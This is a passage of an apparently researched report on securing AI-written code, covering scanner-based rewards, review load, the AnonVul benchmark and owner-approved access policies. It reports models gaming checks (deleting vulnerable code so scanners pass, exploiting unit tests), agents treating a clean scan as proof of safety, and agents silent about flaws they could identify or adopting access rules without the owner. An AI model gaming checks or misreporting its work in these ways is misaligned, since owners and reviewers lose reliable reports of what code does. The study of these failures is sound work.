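Quality is 1 if the analysis finds no defects and 0 otherwise, function is the share of unit tests passed, and α sets the balance between them. Their models trained with this reward beat the other methods in most comparisons of security and function together. However, the researchers used their own detectors for both the training signal and the security score, so some of the gain may come from code that merely suits those detectors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) points out that models can learn to exploit unit tests too, so those tests are not a complete safeguard either.

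Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. They also rewarded code that stayed close in length and structure to what the code-writing model had produced before training, to discourage empty answers. The safety rate rose by 11 to 16 percent, and the same rate weighted by whether the code works rose by about 10 percent. Earlier training methods had lowered the weighted rate by 14 to 54 percent.

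*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four earlier techniques for security and function on the same code. One of these, PromSec, rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no problems. With GPT-3.5, the share of programs that passed the scanner Bandit rose from 75 to 85 percent, but the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 51 to 32 percent. The share that passed both the unit tests and three scanners fell from 32 to 24 percent.

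Dai and colleagues then read programs from one model that had worked but were insecure until the techniques made them "secure" but useless. In 60 to 92 percent of these, depending on the technique, the model had simply removed the vulnerable code. The scanners also missed many real vulnerabilities. In a manually checked sample from another model, CodeQL found only two of 21.

Agents can also drift towards satisfying a check during a project, without any training. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve small programs over ten rounds, for example by adding features or making them faster. One experiment with GPT-5-Nano compared gates, which are checks a change must pass before it enters the program. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs before and after for hidden weaknesses that Semgrep might not recognise.

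| Gate on each change | Programs with more serious Semgrep findings | Programs with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| The researchers' full system | 0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep gate removed all the deterioration that Semgrep could detect, while hidden deterioration rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. Their figures don't support this, since the model added and deleted about 71,000 lines with the Semgrep gate and about 72,000 without any gate. Judging by the experiment's design, there were probably 96 runs per gate, so the increase would be from 12 programs to 20 and could be due to chance. The stronger finding is that hidden weaknesses remained common when Semgrep reported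 no deterioration.

Some of these weaknesses are also debatable. In one example, the model deleted a function that validated input, but the database query was still safe from injection. In another, which is closer to defect (e), a user asked for "an administrator shortcut" and the model added a path that bypassed the permission checks. Semgrep did not report the bypass. It is up to the owner whether administrators should have such a path.

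The full system did better because it identifies protections in the existing code and rejects changes that remove them. It also rejected 39 percent of the proposed changes and completed only 77 percent of the tasks. At the marketplace, it could have protected a ticket check if somebody had already written one, but the application that the agent delivered had none.

None of these studies provides evidence on design-level weaknesses, because none trained or tested a model against rules that only one owner could supply. The closest result comes from Einstein and colleagues, whose prompts, refined against Semgrep, reduced every type of weakness except code injection and missing authentication, and left the share of programs passing their tests largely unchanged. The researchers suspect that authentication requires higher-level design decisions that a single file may not capture. A scanner-based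 reward would also not reward a model for adding the ticket check, because, as *SPLASH* (2026) notes, missing checks often match no scanner rule.

A language model used as the judge may detect more, but the code's appearance can influence its verdict. Farinha's judge twice gave a requirement number in a code comment as its reason for passing the code.

### Recording the policy first

The simplest remedy is to put the owner's rules in a file before the agent writes any code, and to block the agent from editing that file. The checker then compares the program with a fixed D, so a ticket rule the agent overlooked shows up as a mismatch. The agent also can't turn a failed check into a pass by loosening the document.

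An imperfect file can still be useful. When Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with deliberately vague task descriptions, the resulting tests still detected more faults than tests written with the code in view.

The drawback is that legitimate changes have to wait for the owner. If an outside accountant needs access to invoices, the agent can't add the rule and the page in one step. If the agent writes the policy file itself, recording the policy before the code doesn't prevent an honest but wrong guess, such as "Support staff may read any invoice."

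### Asking the owner to approve the rules

Of these remedies, only the owner's approval directly addresses whether the document matches what the owner intends (D ⊆ I). As a precedent, Farinha's manual requires an application security engineer to formally approve an application's classification at the upper two risk levels. The marketplace's owner could approve access rules in the same way, reading only a few sentences instead of the code.

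Approval takes time and attention, and it could easily become a formality. An owner who receives forty rules along with a working application has a strong incentive to accept them all. The agent could instead ask "When may support staff read an invoice?" before it starts. Answering that takes longer than confirming a rule, but the owner can't do it by clicking "approve".

### Tests from a separate author

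A new session of the same model is the simplest separate author, and using one raised the share of faults detected from 14 to 25 percent, which still left three quarters undetected. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models' tests detected at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

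Tests written by humans don't necessarily catch more bugs. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with relevant project context detected 69 percent of 29 real bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2 percent. The comparison probably favours the model, because it concerns tests written when a bug is fixed, and the human tests were general-purpose.

A separate test author also needs the right information. The marketplace's short task doesn't mention tickets, so a second model or an outside tester who receives only that task can't test for them. Their tests might catch something the first agent left out of both its code and its tests, but not a wrong guess it made because the task lacked the information.

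The client can also give the agent the rules but withhold the tests. The agent would receive the sentence about open tickets but not the nine requests that test it, so it couldn't write code that handles only those nine cases. However, it would also have less help finding its mistakes.

Withheld tests can also end without a result. In Farinha's main BaxBench run, the security tests didn't finish for ten of the 28 applications written with requirements, compared with five of those written without. The stricter applications rejected inputs that the exploits needed. Telling the agent which test failed also reveals something about that test, so after enough rounds the client needs new tests.

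### Listing the agent's own decisions

The client can require the agent to give a source for every rule in its documentation:

| Rule | Source |
|---|---|
| A refund above 500 euros needs a second person | Owner: "A refund above 500 euros needs a second person to approve it" |
| Support staff may read any invoice | Agent's decision |
| A basket accepts quantities from 1 to 99 | Agent's decision |

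This turns an honest guess into a question the owner can answer, and it takes the agent very little effort. A longer list takes the owner more time to review, so the agent should put decisions about access and money before those about basket sizes.

The client should explicitly require the list, because Sun and colleagues found that agents could often identify the flaw in their own code when asked but rarely mentioned it when they finished a task.

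An agent can list only the decisions it noticed. A script can reduce this problem by generating a row for every combination of role and action in the application, so that "support staff, read an invoice" appears even if the agent never considered it. An agent under pressure to report few decisions of its own might also attribute its decisions to the owner. The script can check that the words the agent quotes appear in the owner's brief, but a person has to judge whether they support the rule.

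## What is left for review, and how well people and models do it

Someone has to judge whether the owner's words support a rule that the agent attributes to them. Unlike a script, a good reviewer may know what the owner intends from working at the company, or can ask. A good reviewer can also judge whether the written policy is any good. For example, the marketplace's ticket rule restricts very little if clerks can open tickets themselves, because a clerk who wants to read a stranger's invoice can open a ticket on it first. The code could follow the rule perfectly and pass all nine invoice tests without preventing this.

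Human reviewers don't automatically know an application's intended access policy. A consultant who receives only the code and the ASVS has the same information as a scanner, and consultants often start with only that. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, the intended policy is usually undocumented or scattered through the business logic. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that blocks forbidden requests while an application runs, also acknowledges that the system needs to know who owns a record before it can reliably detect that someone is reading another person's.

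The table shows what a reviewer of the marketplace could answer with and without the owner's four rules.

| Question | With the code only | With the code and the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice page check anything besides the login? | No | No |
| May a clerk open an invoice that has no ticket? | Cannot tell | No, so the code is wrong |
| Is 5,000 euros the right limit for unapproved refunds? | Cannot tell | No, it should be 500 |
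| May a clerk refund 900 euros in two parts? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, because the rule doesn't cover it |
| Should clerks be able to open tickets themselves? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, so someone must ask the owner |

### How often people notice security flaws

Reviewers also miss flaws they could recognise without any policy. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an experiment in which developers often overlooked a well-known, easy-to-detect vulnerability. Many more found it when the researchers told them the change contained one.

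Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a weaker hint in *Less is More*. They had 150 people, 71 percent of whom reported at least three years of professional experience, review code online. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even one tailored to the change and its vulnerabilities.

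Many of these reviewers evidently knew enough to find the flaw but weren't looking for it. Similarly, in the coding sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed, only two of 14 engineers noticed a security problem unprompted. A client can therefore benefit greatly from one sentence of instruction.

The benefit is probably smaller for design-level weaknesses. If the client asks a reviewer to focus on security, the reviewer may wonder why clerks can read every invoice, but still can't tell whether the owner wants them to. Neither experiment shows how often reviewers raise such questions or get answers.

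### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers also have less attention to give each pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

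| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Review was thinner for all code, not just AI-written changes. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

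Developers did not undo merged changes more often. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that the measure misses many defects. It would almost certainly miss defect (e). A support page that shows every invoice works well for the clerks, so nobody has a reason to undo the change.

This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had a public target, so the change may have been smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. This share stayed roughly constant. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. In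 open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

### Closer review for changes labelled as security work

Reviewers could compensate by concentrating on changes that affect security, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and confirmed 1,293 as security-related. Project maintainers merged 61.5 percent of the security-related pull requests they closed, compared with 77.3 percent of the others. The security-related ones also received more comments (an average of 2.5, compared with 1.0) and took longer to close (a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11).

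Much of this difference has other explanations. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a measure of a pull request's size, and most of the security-related pull requests had long descriptions. Among all pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged about 86 percent of the security-related ones and 84 percent of the others. They merged security-related pull requests less often only when the descriptions were longer, at 53.4 percent against 60.2 percent for the others.

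The median time to close a pull request was about 36 times as long for security-related pull requests as for ordinary ones, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as long within each agent's pull requests. The overall difference depends heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about two thirds of all the pull requests but a much smaller share of the security-related ones. Maintainers closed half of Codex's ordinary pull requests within about a minute.

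In the same projects, maintainers also merged a larger share of security-related changes from people (79.2 percent) than from agents. This suggests some extra caution towards agents, though merge rates and waiting times can't show whether reviewers found any flaws.

Such caution might not help the marketplace either. The study selected pull requests whose main purpose was security, starting with keywords in their titles and descriptions. An agent that builds a support desk would submit it as a new feature, perhaps with the title "Add invoice view for support staff". Reviewers would have no obvious cue to look more closely, even though the change contains defect (e).

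### AnonVul: finding business-logic flaws in real applications

Models could take over some of the reading that people no longer have time for. AnonVul, by Yang and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether models can find design-level weaknesses. The researchers began with 154 flaws in open-source software published between January 2025 and March 2026. They dropped 22, including 15 for which public sources didn't provide enough evidence of how the flawed and repaired versions behaved.

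For each of the remaining 132 cases, an oracle built from the expert-checked specification checks for the forbidden effect. The effect is mainly a change in stored data in 59 cases, protected content in a response in 59, and another event, such as a message to an outside server, in 14. The researchers removed product names, version numbers and other clues so that an agent couldn't simply recall a published flaw.

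Each of six agents attempted each flaw twice, once with access to only the running application and once with access to the source code as well. An attempt ended after 20 minutes or five dollars of spending. To succeed, the agent had to carry out the attack.

| Model | Running application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
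| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Source code helped every model, GPT-5.4 most. Together, the six models found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. They did better on flaws involving access to someone else's records or permissions than on flaws in workflows. None found any of the flaws that Yang and colleagues classify as depending on semantic context.

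The researchers then chose ten flaws that all six agents had missed, added two newer models, and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the eight would have stayed within the original limits, so a fresh attempt or a different model may have mattered as much as the higher limits. The provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so AnonVul does not measure what that model can do.

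In another experiment, the researchers restored the software's identity for 20 flaws, and the success rate rose from 21.25 to 40.83 percent. With Copyparty, a file server, it rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12. The product's identity could also mislead an agent. Kimi K2.6 recognised Gitea, an application for hosting code, and spent its attempt on old flaws unrelated to the one it was supposed to find. The lower rate is the better guide for a newly built marketplace, since a model can't have learned its flaws from published reports.

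AnonVul is stricter than code review in two ways. Agents got no credit for finding flaws other than the intended one. GPT-5.4, for example, reported four real defects in Gitea but missed the intended one. Agents also got no credit for identifying a possible flaw without proving it. Kimi K2.6 read the source of n8n, a workflow automation tool, and found that the function for stopping a job didn't check whether the caller had access to that job, but it never tested this by trying to stop somebody else's job. The same observation from a human reviewer would have been useful.

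### Making a model read every page

A model's results also depend on how its work is organised. In Duarte and colleagues' study of 30 published access-control flaws, the system that examined one page at a time found 19. The same model found only three when the researchers let it choose how to audit each application. It used an average of 59 of the 200 turns allowed, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the audit complete.

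Most of the improvement came from giving the model a list of pages and making it examine each one, which raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. The researchers then required the model to also state what each page should guarantee and describe a request that would break that guarantee. With this addition, the model found one more flaw, and the average number of reports per application fell from 119 to 77. Using a stronger model made less difference, as Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 of the 27 flaws whose pages were on the list and the original model found 19.

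A client can usefully require a review to cover every page, and a script can check that it did. The median cost of a full run was $44 per application, which most companies could afford.

People still have to read the reports. Another model confirmed only about half of them. The system gave most of them its highest confidence rating, so the ratings wouldn't help a reviewer decide which to read first. At ten minutes per report, 77 reports would take almost 13 hours. One run may not be enough. When the researchers analysed eight of the smaller applications five times each, the system found four of the eight flaws every time, two only sometimes and two never.

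### Recovering a policy and choosing one

These results could mean that capable models will soon find design-level weaknesses routinely. Duarte and colleagues went from finding three flaws to finding 18 without a new model, and AnonVul's main test doesn't include the strongest current models. About 65 percent of the failures in that test had causes that better models might well overcome, such as repeating a fruitless search or mistaking an error page for a successful attack.

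The remaining 34.6 percent, in which the agent failed to work out who should not be allowed to do what, support a more sceptical reading. This was the most common kind of failure. It accounted for 59.1 percent of the failures of Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model, but only 28.1 percent of those of Kimi K2.6, probably because an agent that gets stuck early never has to decide what the rule is. If so, agents will fail more often at this point as they get better at testing.

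However, an agent can fail to infer a rule even when it has enough evidence. In Gitea, a collaborator with read-only access must not be able to download an unpublished release. Opus 4.8 inferred this rule from the running application alone. GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 did so only when they could also read the source code. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* lists variable names, comments and related parts of the program as evidence a model can use to reconstruct a policy. More capable models should also be better at inferring such rules.

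How far that helps depends on where the rule can be found:

| Where the rule can be found | Example | What a better model can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the application or in common practice | A buyer may not read a stranger's invoice | Infer the rule and find violations |
| Only in the owner's head | Support staff need an open ticket | Ask the owner |
| Nowhere, because nobody has decided | Whether an outside accountant may read invoices | Explain the options and ask the owner to choose |

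The optimistic reading is quite persuasive for the first row but not for the other two, where even a perfect reader of code would find nothing. A model could still recommend a cautious rule for the accountant, and the owner might welcome it. But if the agent adopts its own recommendation without asking, it makes a decision that belongs to the owner.

These studies don't show how many real weaknesses belong in each row. AnonVul contains only published flaws, which favours the first row. AnonVul also didn't test agents that had been given the relevant rule in writing, so it is unclear how many of the 468 failures of inference the owner could have prevented by stating the rule.

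A model that recognises a well-known product may also know how the product is supposed to behave. The experiment with restored identities is consistent with this, since only 4.9 percent of its failures came from not inferring the rule. But it covered only 20 of the flaws, and the researchers assigned some poorly documented failures to another category, which may have lowered the figure.

### Questions worth sending to a reviewer

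A standard can require a named person to answer particular questions about an application, even if its authors can't know the answers. "Is the authorization adequate?" is a poor choice, because a reviewer without the policy can only guess. It is better to ask for a decision about something specific:

- Which access rules did the agent choose itself, and does the owner accept them?
- Which pages can anyone open, and did somebody intend this for each of them?
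- Who can bring about the condition that a rule depends on, such as an open ticket?
- Can someone combine several permitted actions to do something the owner would refuse, such as splitting a refund?
- For each rule, what is the closest case that the application should refuse?

A developer can compile the list of open pages, but only the owner can accept the agent's rules. A model could prepare both lists and suggest combinations of actions for people to consider.

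Checklists failed in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a list. These questions have a somewhat different purpose, since they are meant to gather missing facts about the business and not merely to remind reviewers what a vulnerability looks like. Finding out whether they work better would take a separate experiment. One could give reviewers an application with a known violation of its owner's policy and compare how many find the violation when given the policy, the questions, both or neither.

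### A record that someone else can check

When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the project's history shows a name and a date. An auditor can't tell from this whether the reviewer looked at the access check or had ever seen the ticket rule. For the support desk, a more useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version of the code and of the access rules |
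| What the reviewer had | The code, the owner's four rules and the results of the nine invoice requests |
| Question | May a clerk read an invoice after its ticket has closed? |
| Answer | No, according to the owner |
| Evidence | The application refused a clerk who had only a closed ticket |
| Not examined | The monthly spreadsheet of invoices from the accounts department |

Two auditors could send the same request to the same version of the application, compare the response with the owner's answer and reach the same verdict. They could see who gave that answer and what question it answered, but couldn't establish that it was wise. The last entry matters because a reviewer who finds nothing may not have looked everywhere. Duarte and colleagues criticize the agent that chose its own path for leaving no record of what it hadn't read.

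The record also has to show when a review is out of date. Duarte and colleagues reuse an earlier verdict on a page only if none of the files the page depends on have changed. In a typical comparison of two versions, they could keep 37 percent of the verdicts, and in eight of 30 cases they could keep none. The owner's answers last longer. Whether a clerk may read an invoice after its ticket has closed depends on the business, so the answer remains valid until the owner changes the policy, and agents don't have to ask the same question several times a day. Only the test has to run again after each code change, and a machine can do that.
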